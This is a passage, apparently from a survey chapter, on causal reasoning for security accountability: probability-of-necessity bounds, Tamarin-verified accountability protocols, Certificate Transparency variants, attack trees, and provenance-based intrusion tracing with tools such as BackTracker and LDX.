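Suppose a request reached the attacker's server with X = 1. If Y = U, the coin must have come up 1, and the request would have gone there even with X = 0. If Y = X xor U, the coin must have come up 0, and with X = 0 the request would have gone to the safe server. The setting was therefore a but-for cause only in the second model. To tell the models apart, an investigator would have to read the router's code or replay the request with the same coin toss and a different setting.

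### Bounding the probability of necessity

Frequencies can still rule out some answers. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study the probability of necessity (PN), which is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without an action, given that both occurred. Let p<sub>1</sub> be the rate of the outcome with the action and p<sub>0</sub> the rate without it. If there is no confounding, meaning that the cases with and without the action are otherwise comparable, then

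max{0, p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>} / p<sub>1</sub> ≤ PN ≤ min{p<sub>1</sub>, 1 − p<sub>0</sub>} / p<sub>1</sub>

Suppose 40% of systems with a certain misconfiguration leak data, compared with 10% of systems without it. If a misconfigured system has leaked, the probability that it would not have leaked without the misconfiguration has a lower bound of (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.4 = 0.75 and an upper bound of 0.4 / 0.4 = 1.

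To see why the rates leave a range, consider 1,000 misconfigured systems, of which 400 leak. Without the misconfiguration, 100 of the 1,000 would leak, but they need not be among those 400:

| | Leak only with the misconfiguration | Leak either way | Leak only without it | Never leak | PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The misconfiguration never prevents a leak | 300 | 100 | 0 | 600 | 300/400 = 0.75 |
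| It prevents as many leaks as possible | 400 | 0 | 100 | 500 | 400/400 = 1 |

For the router, both rates are one half, so the bounds are 0 and 1. Each of the two router models attains one of these bounds.

The lower bound exceeds one half whenever the action more than doubles the risk. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often used a doubling of risk as a criterion for legal responsibility. They consider this a conservative reading of the "more probable than not" standard, because a smaller increase does not show that the harm would probably have occurred without the action. For example, if the leak rate were 40% with the action and 30% without it, PN could be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.

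PN has the same weaknesses as the but-for test, so it is 0 for Suzy in the stolen-key case. Tian and Pearl accept that PN is too crude for outcomes that happen in several stages.

They derive their bounds by treating the unknown proportions, like those in the table, as variables in a linear programme, a standard optimisation method. The data limit these proportions, and the bounds are the lowest and highest values of PN still possible. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the range by adding limits from an incomplete causal diagram. A modeller can therefore use the mechanisms that are known without guessing the rest, though any mistake in the diagram carries over to the bounds. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the bounds to outcomes with ordered levels, which could include the severity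 of a breach. *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models* (2025) uses machine learning for the estimation, but still relies on Tian and Pearl's bounds when the data do not determine a single value.

### Common causes, feedback and adversaries

The assumption of no confounding is often doubtful. Teams that misconfigure one setting may be careless in other ways, so carelessness may explain part of the gap between 40% and 10%. If an unmeasured common cause like this is possible, the observed rates alone are compatible with any PN from 0 to 1.

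Tian and Pearl show that combining the observed rates with an experiment can narrow the range again. The lower bound becomes

(P(leak) − P(leak under do(X = 0))) / P(misconfigured and leak)

or 0 if this is negative. Suppose half of all systems are misconfigured. Then 25% of all systems leak, and 20% are misconfigured and leak. A trial now corrects the setting on a random sample of all systems. If 10% of the sample leak, the lower bound is 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75, as before. If 20% leak, it falls to 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25. The upper bound is 1 in both cases.

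Combining experimental and observational data can also be much more informative than using either alone. In Tian and Pearl's hypothetical lawsuit over a drug, 1.6% of patients in a trial die with the drug and 1.4% die without it, so the drug seems to make little difference. Outside the trial, where patients choose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 who take the drug die, as do 28 of the 1,000 who don't. Those 28 are 1.4% of all 2,000 patients, the same as the trial's death rate without the drug. Barring sampling error, this means that nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, so PN is 1. This method requires both kinds of data from the same population, and few companies that suffer a breach will have run the experiment.

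Feedback causes a different problem, because the definitions of actual causation above assume models without loops. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a careless camper who will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and who will start a fire if he goes. With one variable for "fire", he goes exactly when there is no fire, and there is a fire exactly when he goes, so the equations have no solution. Using separate variables for fires in May and June removes the loop.

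An investigator can treat computer systems in the same way. When a server slows down, its users' software may retry their requests, which slows the server further. Separate variables for the server's speed and the retries in each second would remove this loop, but ten minutes of activity would then need 1,200 variables. SAT-based tools can check whether a particular event was a cause in a model of that size, but the model is far too large for the algorithm that lists every cause.

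Adversaries can change the mechanism. Tian and Pearl warn that using their bounds to choose a policy requires assuming that the mechanism stays constant over time. They find this assumption reasonable for physical devices but less so for economies, where people react to one another. Attackers react too. If a company corrects the misconfiguration everywhere, attackers who used to exploit it may look for another way in, and the 10% leak rate may rise.

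A modeller can give the attacker's choice its own equation, but then has to guess how the attacker would respond to defences that nobody has tried. The problem is smaller for a single past breach, because correcting one system would probably not have changed attackers' general habits. But a determined attacker might have tried another route into the same system.

### Assumptions that force a single answer

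An investigator who wants a single number instead of a range can assume monotonicity, which here means that the misconfiguration never prevents a leak. If there is also no confounding, PN is exactly 0.75. But misconfigurations sometimes prevent leaks, for example by breaking the connection an attacker would have used to send the data out, and the two leak rates don't show how often this happens. Tian and Pearl give a test that can refute monotonicity when both experimental and observational data are available, but passing the test does not prove monotonicity.

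Many outcomes have more than two possible values, such as which tool an AI agent calls next. A Gumbel-max model gives a single answer in these cases too:

1. Take the logarithm of each option's probability.
2. Add a separate random number to each, drawn from a bell-shaped but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution.
3. Choose the option with the highest total.

This procedure selects each option with exactly the right probability. To answer a counterfactual question, the investigator draws random numbers consistent with the actual choice, keeps them, changes the probabilities, and checks which option now has the highest total. Repeating this many times gives a probability for each option.

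For yes-or-no outcomes, the Gumbel-max model gives the same answer as monotonicity, so PN in the leak example is again 0.75. For the router, the model implies that the setting never affects the outcome, because the setting does not change the probabilities. If the true equation is Y = X xor U, that conclusion is wrong for every request, and no data on frequencies would reveal the mistake. An AI agent's software may also use its random numbers in some other way that produces the same probabilities. The Gumbel-max answer could then differ from what the agent would have done with the same random numbers.

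### When experts disagree

*Graded Causation and Defaults* provides a precise way to describe disputes about which model is right, but no technique for settling them. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest in their earlier paper that people who are unsure can assign probabilities to the rival models and calculate the probability that an act was a cause. For example, a panel of experts might give a 60% chance that Suzy preempted Billy, 10% that Billy preempted Suzy, and 30% that neither preempted the other.

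| | Probability of being a cause by itself | Probability of being at least part of a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Suzy's reading of the encrypted key | 60% | 90% |
| Billy's reading of the encrypted key | 10% | 40% |

These figures are only as reliable as the panel's weights. If the experts favoured the first model because of Billy's better history in the company, the 60% figure reflects that preference.

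A language model could also read an incident report and propose variables and arrows, which would be quicker than convening a panel. An investigator would still have to check the equations, because the same arrows fit a breach that required two actions together and a breach that either action alone would have caused. Repeated proposals from one language model are not independent, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are correct.

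The investigator can avoid weights by reporting only what every plausible model implies. All three models of the stolen key imply that the theft would not have happened if neither administrator had read the encrypted key. That conclusion holds regardless of who preempted whom, but it does not identify the thief.

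## Accountability in security protocols

The stolen-key case is open to dispute partly because nobody had written down exactly how each administrator should behave. A security protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages in tasks such as logging in or counting votes, leaves less room for dispute because it prescribes a program for each party. A party deviates when it does anything its program would not have done. AI agents have no such prescribed program, so Du and Chen require someone to declare a reference standard, such as the vendor's own agent running with a clean prompt. A different standard can produce a different verdict.

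A party can deviate from a protocol without causing harm. *Distributed Security* (2026) defines an accountable system as one that can detect any deviation and identify who was responsible. This is often impossible on an open network, because two dishonest parties can pass each other a secret without anyone noticing. Detecting deviations may also single out the wrong people. In an example Datta and colleagues take from the film *Flight*, a pilot breaks the rules by drinking and snorting cocaine before a flight, but the plane goes into a dive because maintenance staff had not replaced a faulty part. The pilot might deserve to lose his licence, and the maintenance staff might deserve prison.

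### Which program actions caused the violation?

In their main example, Datta and colleagues describe a user who logs in to a server with a password. The user first asks for the server's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages that only the server can read. The user then checks the key with three notaries and accepts it if at least two confirm it. An adversary intercepts the request and sends its own key, and all three notaries falsely confirm that the key belongs to the server. The user encrypts the password with the adversary's key, and the adversary decrypts it and logs in to the user's account. Meanwhile, a second user exchanges messages with the server and then with a third user.

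The investigator starts with a complete log of these actions and works in two phases:

1. **Find a minimal prefix of the log.** Cut as much as possible from the end of each party's record, as long as every run that contains the remaining actions still ends in a violation. This removes the conversation between the second and third users. It keeps the second user's exchange with the server, because the server had that exchange before it let the adversary in.
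2. **Remove actions that only let a program proceed.** Replace some of the remaining actions with placeholders that return arbitrary values. If the violation still occurs whatever those values are, the original actions were not part of the cause. Keep a set of actions that guarantees the violation and from which nothing more can go.

The second phase removes one notary and the second user's exchange with the server. The user's program waits for three replies, so an investigator must replace the removed notary's reply with a placeholder rather than delete it. The other two notaries still form a majority. If placeholders replaced two replies, the user might receive only one confirmation and reject the key. Each cause therefore includes exactly two notaries, along with the adversary, the user and the server. Two notaries can be chosen from three in three ways, so there are three independent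 causes, and each notary appears in two of them.

The result depends on how closely the hypothetical runs must follow the log. If each program only had to repeat its own steps, the parties might exchange messages in a different order and the violation might disappear. Requiring every action to happen in the original order would be too strict. Datta and colleagues keep each party's actions in their original order and pair each received message with the same sent message as in the log, but let unconnected actions happen in any order.

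All three causes include the user, who did nothing wrong. Datta and colleagues accept this because they treat blame as a separate question. An investigator can afterwards clear everyone who followed their prescribed program, and some parties whose deviations were harmless. For example, the server deviated only by answering the second user. This filtering makes sense only if the prescribed programs are sound, so Datta and colleagues require that no violation can occur when everyone follows them.

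A cause provably exists whenever the violated property meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety property, meaning that any violation occurs within finitely many steps and cannot be undone later. Second, reordering unconnected actions by different parties must not change whether a violation occurred. This second condition excludes race conditions, where the order itself may be the cause. The programs in the model also have no loops or branches, so applying the method to ordinary software would require changing some of the definitions.

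### Naming exactly the responsible groups

Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2019), object to treating actions as causes. A server that hands out public keys may contribute to an attack just by doing its job, so a list of causal actions does not settle who misbehaved. They ask instead whether the fact that certain parties deviated at all caused the violation. A group of parties is a cause under three conditions:

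- A violation occurred, and the parties in the group deviated.
- The same violation would still have occurred if all the other deviating parties had behaved honestly.
- No smaller group within it meets the first two conditions.

Suppose any two of A, B and C can together reveal a secret. If A and B reveal it, the group {A, B} is a cause, but neither party alone is. If A and C reveal a different secret in another session, {A, C} is a second, independent cause.

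A verdict function takes a run of a protocol and returns a list of groups to hold accountable. The protocol provides accountability for a security property if, in every possible run, this list contains exactly the groups that caused a violation. The list must be empty if and only if there was no violation. In practice, whoever computes the verdict sees only part of the run, so the protocol must ensure that causing a violation always leaves evidence, such as a digital signature.

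The second condition above requires a rule about which hypothetical runs to consider. Künnemann and colleagues illustrate this with a hospital where a trusted monitor logs requests for patient records. A doctor can get an improper request through by signing it alone or together with the chief of medicine. Suppose they both sign it.

| Which hypothetical runs count? | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Any run in which no additional party is dishonest | The doctor alone, who could have used the first method |
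| Only runs in which the monitor also follows the same path through its program | The doctor and the chief jointly |

The first verdict clears the chief because of something the doctor could have done but didn't. Künnemann and colleagues suggest that most people would reply, "But that is not what happened!" They use the looser rule only for protocols where collusion is not an issue. A third option, taken from criminal law, is to compare only runs with the same kind of violation, much as a court distinguishes death by shooting from death by poisoning. They did not use this option in their proofs because it had no formal definition.

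A protocol usually has infinitely many runs, so nobody can check a verdict function on each one. Künnemann and colleagues therefore break accountability down into conditions that an automated prover can check. They use the prover Tamarin, which either finds an attack or proves that none exists, although it sometimes needs help to finish. Tamarin assumes that the attacker controls the network but cannot break the cryptography. Consider a simple version of the hospital with one doctor and no chief. The verdict function blames the doctor if the monitor carried out an improper request with the doctor's signature, and otherwise blames nobody. The conditions for this version are as follows.

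| Condition | What the prover must show |
|---|---|
| Exhaustiveness and exclusiveness | Every run falls under exactly one of the two cases |
| Sufficiency | An attacker who has the doctor's signing key can get an improper request through |
| Verifiability | If the log contains no improper request with the doctor's signature, no improper request went through |
| Minimality | Nobody can get an improper request through without the doctor's key |
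| Uniqueness | The doctor's signature appears on such a request only if the attacker controls the doctor |
| Completeness | The verdict leaves out no other group that it should include |

The verdict function provides accountability if and only if all the conditions hold. A trace property is one that a prover can check by looking at single runs. Künnemann and colleagues take their result as a refutation of Datta and colleagues' claim that accountability is not a trace property, since combinations of such checks are enough to verify accountability.

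The proofs assume that a single attacker controls all dishonest parties. Without this assumption, one dishonest party, B, could secretly signal another, A, to attack, and an observer who saw only the attack could not tell whether B was involved. Künnemann and colleagues conclude that accountability is impossible in that setting, because nobody can rule out secret channels. The single-attacker model cannot represent B's signal, so a proof of accountability does not show that investigators could find someone who secretly instigated an attack.

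### What the prover verified and what failed

In the simplest case where accountability fails, a sender gives a value to a judge and to a messenger, who should forward it to the judge. If the judge receives two different values, either the sender sent different values or the messenger altered one, and no verdict function can distinguish these cases. Accountability holds if the sender must sign the value and the messenger must forward the signature.

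Künnemann and colleagues also tested three protocols from practice or earlier research:

| Protocol | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | Publish the certificates that websites use to prove their identity | Accountability holds in a simplified model |
| OCSP stapling | Let a website show that nobody has revoked its certificate | Holds if the service that reports the certificate's status is trusted, and fails otherwise |
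| Kroll's Accountable Algorithms | Let people check that an authority applied the same secret policy to everyone | The original allows false accusations, but two repaired versions provide accountability |

OCSP stapling fails because a dishonest status service can report that a certificate is good after its owner has revoked it. Even the positive result required assuming that a website revokes its certificate whenever it gives away its secret key.

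In Kroll's protocol, a tax office might commit to a secret income threshold for extra scrutiny, then publish a proof that it handled each return accordingly without revealing the threshold. An earlier analysis had found that any taxpayer could falsely accuse the office of cheating. Künnemann and colleagues added signatures and had taxpayers commit to their own inputs so that neither side could later lie about what the taxpayer had sent. Tamarin verified two repaired versions, one in just over an hour and a half and the other in about half an hour.

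In the repaired versions, anyone, including a journalist, can compute the verdict, but only if they have access to an oracle that indicates whether the result was correct. These versions need it because the tax office might tamper with the log and still reach the right result, in which case the definition requires an empty verdict. Künnemann and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could work without the oracle.

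### Unlimited numbers of participants

The 2019 method requires the analyst to name every party in advance and give a verdict for each combination. Just three servers that might each cheat produce seven combinations, and many real protocols have no fixed list of participants. *Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants* (Morio and Künnemann, 2021) solves this with case tests, each of which describes one way of causing a violation and has blanks for the parties responsible.

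Suppose a manager can leak a company's user data alone, but an employee needs a second employee's help. Two case tests cover every leak:

- Manager *m* leaked data.
- Employees *x* and *y* leaked data together.

The verdict contains every set of parties that can fill the blanks in a test so that the test fits the run. For example, if managers M1 and M2 each leak data alone, and each pair of the employees E1, E2 and E3 leaks data together, the verdict is {M1}, {M2}, {E1, E2}, {E1, E3} and {E2, E3}. The same two tests, one for a single manager and one for a pair of employees, work however many people the company employs.

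Case tests also formalise the idea of comparing runs with the same kind of violation. A hypothetical run is considered only if every match it contains between a test and a set of parties also occurred in the actual run. The analyst's choice of tests therefore helps determine which violations are treated as the same. Morio and Künnemann also corrected the earlier work, in which one version of the completeness condition was incompatible with the definition of accountability.

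Tamarin now supports case tests directly. According to the Tamarin Prover manual, an analyst writes *n* tests and a security property, and the tool generates 6*n* + 1 statements to prove. For the data leak, which has two tests, that makes 13 statements, and Tamarin proves each in at most 20 steps. A failed statement helps to locate the problem. It may show that the tests miss a possible violation, or that a test blames an honest party. Some failures mean only that a test needs rewriting, and accountability may still hold.

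The method also needs a replacement property, which roughly means that if one set of parties can cause a violation in a certain way, any other eligible set could have done the same. Tamarin's automatic check for this property is crude and issues a warning even for the data leak, because the model contains rules such as "nobody is both a manager and an employee". The analyst then has to confirm by hand that these rules don't break the property.

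Morio and Künnemann compared the two methods on a mix network, which hides who sent a message by passing messages through a chain of servers that each decrypt and shuffle them. Senders can check whether their message survived each stage.

| Servers in the chain | Statements to prove, 2019 method | Statements to prove, case tests | Time, 2019 method | Time, case tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 7 | 133 s | 124 s |
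| 3 | 46 | 7 | 2,146 s | 1,373 s |
| 4 | 149 | 7 | 23,827 s | 14,178 s |
| 5 | 544 | 7 | Ran out of memory | 134,160 s |

The case tests covered any number of sessions, while the older method covered only one. But a chain of five servers still took about 37 hours to verify, so case tests do not make long chains easy to verify.

These times apply when senders blame only the first server whose output lacks their message. Accountability holds under this rule. It fails for chains of two or more servers if senders blame every server whose output lacks the message, because once one server tampers with a message, the output of honest servers further along also lacks the original.

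### Certificate Transparency without trusted logs

The 2019 proof for Certificate Transparency used a model with one certificate authority, one log and two honest auditors. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026) uses a much more detailed model and finds that the protocol's accountability depends heavily on whom one trusts.

A certificate authority signs certificates which state that a public key belongs to a website. A browser accepts a certificate only if the operators of two logs have signed promises to publish it, usually within 24 hours. Monitors then search the logs for certificates that the website's owner never requested. If a monitor finds one, it can blame the authority that signed it. Many authorities get their power to sign from a root authority, which must list them in a public database. If the signing authority is not in the database,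 the root authority is to blame instead.

The monitor can do none of this if a corrupt log promises to publish a fraudulent certificate and then hides it. The browser accepts the certificate, the monitor finds nothing, and nobody gets the blame. Treitz compares ways of closing this gap:

| Version | Whom one must trust to hold certificate authorities accountable | Can it hold logs accountable? |
|---|---|---|
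| Standard Certificate Transparency | The logs and the monitor | No |
| Gossiping, in which browsers send the monitor the summaries of the log that they received | The logs and the monitor | Yes, with a trusted monitor |
| Auditing, in which browsers send the monitor certificates and the logs' promises | The monitor | Yes, with a trusted monitor |
| Auditing with signed receipts from the monitor | Neither the logs nor the monitor | Yes |

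Gossiping can reveal that a log has served different versions to different people. But the monitor doesn't have the missing certificate, so it cannot determine whether the certificate was fraudulent or the log withheld a legitimate one. Auditing gives the monitor the certificate, along with the authority's signature. In the last version, a monitor that ignores a fraudulent certificate has already signed a receipt for it, which the website's owner can use as evidence. Treitz offers this version to show that monitors can be accountable, not as a worked-out proposal. All four versions rely on the website's owner to say which certificates are genuine.

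Chrome already audits certificates, but only a random sample of them and only for users who opt in. If each fraudulent certificate has a probability *p* of being audited, the chance of catching at least one of *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 1%, an attacker who uses 100 fraudulent certificates has a 63% chance of being caught, but one who uses a single certificate against a single target has a 1% chance. Auditing also reveals part of a user's browsing history to Google, which runs the monitor.

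Treitz also criticises an earlier proof by Wrótniak and colleagues that Certificate Transparency provides accountability. Their definition guarantees at most that someone can identify one responsible party. It cannot blame a log or a monitor, or several parties at once. Künnemann and colleagues had made a related objection, that definitions that test each party separately cannot express joint responsibility. They also found that one such definition could blame a party even in a protocol where no violation was possible. These critics are defending a definition that Künnemann helped develop. But the attack with a corrupt log does not depend on which definition is right, since a browser accepts a fraudulent certificate and the monitor has no evidence against anyone.

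### Security properties as nested causal statements

Causal models can also define what counts as a violation. In *Security Properties as Nested Causal Statements*, Soloviev and Halpern (2021) argue that many security properties concern what caused one thing to cause another. They apply Halpern's 2015 definition of an actual cause, but allow the outcome itself to be a causal statement.

In the main example, a government employee has the authority to release secrets to the press. UFO enthusiasts bribe him, and he reveals that the government has been in contact with aliens. He was allowed to release the secret, and people are generally free to give each other money. The problem is that the bribe determined whether the secret reached the press.

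Let S = 1 if the government is in contact with aliens, B = 1 if the enthusiasts pay the bribe, and P = 1 if the press reports the contact. The employee publishes the truth only if someone pays him, so P = S and B. All three variables are actually 1. The test has two steps:

1. **Did the secret cause the article?** Under do(S = 0), P becomes 0, so it did.
2. **Did the bribe cause the secret to have this effect?** Under do(B = 0), P is 0 whether S is 0 or 1. The secret no longer affects the article, so the bribe did cause it to have this effect.

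This violates robust declassification, the property that an untrusted party must not be the reason why a secret affects something public. The property would hold if the employee would have released the secret anyway, because P would equal S with or without a bribe. It would also hold if the enthusiasts had paid a newspaper to report alien contact whether or not it was true, because P would then equal B and the secret would not affect the article.

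Nesting can also distinguish cases that simple causal statements cannot. Alice is fixing her boss Bob's computer and changes its background from white to blue, her favourite colour. Bob could have objected but did not. Suppose that white and blue are the only options, and consider two versions of Alice:

| If Bob had objected | Alice prefers blue | Alice prefers white |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient Alice leaves the background white | White | White |
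| Defiant Alice chooses the opposite of her favourite colour | White | Blue |

In both versions, the background would have stayed white if Bob had objected, or if he had stayed silent and Alice had preferred white. Bob's silence and Alice's taste are therefore each a cause of the blue background. But if Bob had objected, obedient Alice's taste would have made no difference, while defiant Alice's taste would still have determined the colour. Only in the obedient case, then, did Bob's silence cause Alice's taste to affect his computer, which is what it means for him to have authorised the change. Soloviev and Halpern prove that no unnested causal statement can distinguish two models with this structure if no variable appears in both the cause and the effect.

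Further nesting can express delegation. If Bob lets his secretary supervise Alice, his decision allows the secretary's silence to authorise the change. In each case, a security policy must still specify which variables are secret, which are public and whom to trust. Soloviev and Halpern leave it to future work to turn whole programs into causal models and check these properties automatically.

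## Building causal models from attack trees and system logs

An analyst can readily derive a causal model's equations from a protocol specification. Few companies have a similar specification of what their staff and servers do, but some have attack trees, which security teams draw to estimate risks and plan defences. An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the root. Below the goal are the steps that achieve it, and below each step are the smaller steps needed to carry it out. An OR gate joins steps when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins steps when the attacker needs all of them.

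The stolen-key model covers only part of the tree that Ibrahim and colleagues drew for their industrial partner. The full tree has 12 nodes:

- To steal the master key, decrypt it OR steal it already decrypted.
- To decrypt it, get the pass-phrase AND get the encrypted key.
- To get the pass-phrase, read it from the script OR from the network.
- To get the encrypted key, read it from a file OR from the database.
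- To steal it already decrypted, take it from the key management service. This requires access to the service AND attaching a debugger to it.

The tree lists ways to attack but not who might attack. Ibrahim and colleagues add the suspects and turn the result into a causal model in four steps:

1. **Copy branches for each suspect.** "Get the pass-phrase" becomes "Suzy gets the pass-phrase" and "Billy gets the pass-phrase", with an OR gate above them.
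2. **Turn nodes into variables and gates into equations.**
3. **Add an exogenous variable for each leaf.** The leaf itself stays endogenous, because otherwise it could never count as a cause. The investigator fills in the exogenous variables from logs. For example, if user 1001 is Suzy and the log shows that user 1001 opened the script, the variable for her reading it is 1.
4. **Add preemption relations.** The modeller gives each suspect a suspiciousness score, which might reflect privileges or a criminal record. The less suspicious person's equation then gets an extra condition, such as the "and not S.DK" in Billy's.

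The method assumes that the list of suspects is complete. It also treats an account as a person, so an outsider who stole Suzy's password would appear in the model as Suzy.

### Where to add the suspects

If a branch contains an AND gate, it matters whether the modeller copies the branch above or below that gate. With two suspects and no preemption, the two options give different equations for decrypting the key:

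- Above the gate: decrypted = (S.GetP and S.GetK) or (B.GetP and B.GetK)
- Below the gate: decrypted = (S.GetP or B.GetP) and (S.GetK or B.GetK)

Suppose Suzy reads only the pass-phrase, Billy reads only the encrypted key, and they work together. The first equation gives 0, so the model implies that nobody decrypted the key. The second gives 1, and each person's read is a but-for cause of the decryption.

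Ibrahim and colleagues recommend copying below the gate when collusion is plausible, because the second equation covers every attack that the first one does. They conclude that the second model can also answer every question about a single culprit. But that model has only one decryption variable, so an investigator cannot use it to determine whose decryption caused the theft.

The two equations can also imply different causes. If both administrators read both items, Suzy's reading of the pass-phrase and Billy's reading of the key are a joint cause under the first equation. They are not under the second, because without those two reads Billy would still have the pass-phrase and Suzy the key, and they could have combined them.

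Copying below the gate can also add implausible attacks to the model. On the debugger branch, it would add an attack in which one administrator accesses the service and the other attaches the debugger, which Ibrahim and colleagues consider unlikely. Their tool therefore lets the modeller choose the copying level for each branch.

The tool is fast enough for any tree that a person is likely to draw:

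| Attack tree | Suspects | Copied near the root | Copied at the leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key, 12 nodes | 2 | 37 variables, 0.2 ms | 36 variables, 0.3 ms |
| Stolen key, 12 nodes | 8 | 139 variables, 0.4 ms | 108 variables, 0.4 ms |
| Largest artificial tree, 3,057 nodes | 8 | 24,465 variables, 0.37 s | 18,417 variables, 12 s |

Correctness is harder to measure because there is no standard test of whether a causal model is right. Ibrahim and colleagues used their method on two textbook cases, the arsonists and the rock-throwers. The resulting models had some extra variables, but the researchers judged that these did not change the causal relations.

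They also staged two key thefts on a working system and filled in the variables by hand from its logs. In one, only Billy's actions appeared in the logs, and the model identified him. In the other, the logs implicated both administrators, and the model correctly identified Suzy. But it did so because of the assumed preemption relation between them, so the experiment tests the calculation and not that assumption.

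### Checking a design before an accident

After a breach, an investigator has to work with whatever the system happened to record. Kacianka and Pretschner (2021), in *Designing Accountable Systems*, use structural causal models earlier, while engineers can still change the system:

1. Choose the event that someone should answer for, such as a collision with a pedestrian.
2. List the people and companies that could be accountable. Software cannot be.
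3. Choose a definition of accountability. Under one they take from the social sciences, an agent must explain decisions to a principal, who can punish a refusal.
4. Check whether the system's causal model contains the structure that the definition requires. For this definition, it is a chain from the agent's action, through something like a steering system, to the outcome. If the structure is missing, change the design.

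They apply this to the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, treating the three causal graphs described earlier as alternative designs for the car. Three variables represent the parties: *Uber* is 1 if Uber intervenes, *Volvo* is 1 if the emergency brake on Volvo's chassis is enabled, and *driver* is 1 if the safety driver tries to change course. The brake acts if Volvo = 1 and Uber = 0, and the car hits the pedestrian unless it takes evasive action. The other equations depend on the design:

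| Design | The software acts if | The car takes evasive action if | Could the driver have prevented the crash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver can take over | Uber = 1 | The software, the brake or the driver acts | Yes |
| The driver's input goes through the software | Uber = 1 or driver = 1 | The software or the brake acts | Yes |
| The driver has no influence | Uber = 1 | The software or the brake acts | No |

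In the crash Kacianka and Pretschner analyse, all three variables are 0. They conclude that the third design makes accountability clearest because it leaves only Uber accountable. They add that the other designs might be attractive in practice because, with a human in the loop, the manufacturer is not clearly accountable when the system makes wrong decisions.

However, Volvo is still a but-for cause under their equations in all three designs. If we change Volvo to 1 and leave Uber at 0, the brake works and the car avoids the pedestrian. This happens because one variable represents two of Uber's decisions. In reality, Uber had turned off Volvo's collision avoidance system, and Uber's own software failed to brake. In the model, Uber = 1 turns off the brake but also makes the software act, so no crash can occur. With a separate variable for each decision, Volvo could be 1 in the actual case,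 and changing it would make no difference.

A causal model can also show engineers which data they don't need to record. In the third design, Uber influences both the software and the brake, so a correlation between the software's actions and the car's path may partly reflect the brake. Recording either Uber's decision or the state of the brake is enough to separate the software's effect from the brake's. Recording only one of them saves storage and can protect privacy, but it guarantees an estimate only of the software's general effect. To analyse a particular crash, Kacianka and Pretschner require logs that show what Uber, Volvo and the driver each did.

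In *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models*, Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020) apply the same reasoning to a drone that crashes in bad weather. They find that engineers need to log the pilot's decision, the take-off, the flight and the crash, but not the weather or the pilot's permit. Those logs may be enough to estimate the pilot's effect on crashes, but a court could not tell from them whether this flight was legal.

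The engineers also consider an unseen attacker who might influence both the pilot and the drone. An intrusion detector could stand in for the attacker in the model, although it might miss some attacks. The engineers would not need a detector if the attacker cannot affect the remote control and the pilot can affect the drone only through it. Investigators could then estimate the pilot's effect on the remote control and the remote control's effect on the drone, and combine the two estimates.

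### Tracing back from an alert

If nobody has drawn an attack tree or modelled the design, investigators can start from the operating system's logs. These record system calls, which are programs' requests to do things such as open a file or start another program. A provenance graph built from these logs has a node for each process, file and network connection, and an edge for each interaction between them.

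BackTracker, which King and Chen describe in *Backtracking Intrusions* (2005), searches such a graph backwards from a single suspicious item. A search of this kind works as follows:

1. Start with a suspicious file.
2. Find every process that wrote to the file before the alert.
3. For each of these processes, find what started it and what it read before it wrote to the file.
4. Repeat the search from each new item, using only earlier events.

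King and Chen set up decoy computers and used BackTracker to analyse real attacks on them. In each case, it highlighted the point where the attacker got in.

Such searches run into the dependency explosion mentioned earlier. If each item depends on ten earlier ones, going back three steps leads to 1,000 items. Long-running processes such as web servers make this worse, because the log does not show what they did with the data in memory.

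Some logs contain even less information. In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) built graphs from the records of a commercial security product. These records show when a process began to access data, but not its individual reads and writes or when the access ended. The graphs therefore include dependencies that did not exist.

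Even a perfectly accurate edge would only mean that one thing could have influenced another. A structural equation specifies what would have changed. Suppose a process reads two values, x and y, and writes a third, z, and all three are 1. The provenance graph has the same edges whichever equation the process follows:

| Equation | But-for causes of z = 1 |
|---|---|
| z = x | x |
| z = x and y | x and y, each by itself |
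| z = x or y | Neither by itself |

### Testing an edge by running the program twice

Running a program again with a different input can show what that input would have changed. *LDX* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2016) runs two copies of a program side by side, changes a chosen input in the second copy, such as a secret, and compares the two copies' outputs at chosen points, such as messages to the network. If the outputs differ, the input affected them.

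The two copies might also differ for unrelated reasons, such as the time of day. LDX therefore gives the second copy the results of the first copy's system calls wherever the two are at the same step. Each copy tracks its step with a counter that goes up by one at every system call. If one branch of the program has fewer calls than another, LDX adds the difference to the counter on that branch, so the counters match again when the branches rejoin.

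In one example, a program calculates an employee's raise and sends it to a remote site. LDX runs two copies of the program and changes the employee's secret job title from staff to manager in the second. That copy takes a different branch and makes four system calls instead of two, but each copy's counter is at 7 when it sends the raise. The amounts differ, so the message leaks information about the title.

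Kwon and colleagues compared LDX with two taint trackers, which label data from a chosen source and follow the label as the program copies and uses the data. Across 22 programs, LDX found 340 outputs or other sensitive points that depended on the chosen inputs, while the taint trackers found 107 and 68. The taint trackers missed cases where an input only determines which branch the program takes, as the job title does. They can also miss an input's effect when the input stops the program from changing a value. For example, a program might set x to 0 and then change it to 1 unless a secret number is 10. If the secret is 10, the program never writes to x again, so the tracker has no data to follow, even though x would be 1 with any other secret.

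Almost all of LDX's advantage over the two taint trackers was in finding leaks. On the six programs with known vulnerabilities, LDX and one of the trackers detected all six attacks, and the other tracker detected five.

LDX slowed programs by about 6% on average, compared with a roughly sixfold slowdown for one of the taint trackers. But the second copy needs its own processor and memory, and LDX needs the program's source code. It can also report false dependencies when threads interfere with each other unpredictably, and it misses information that leaks through timing.

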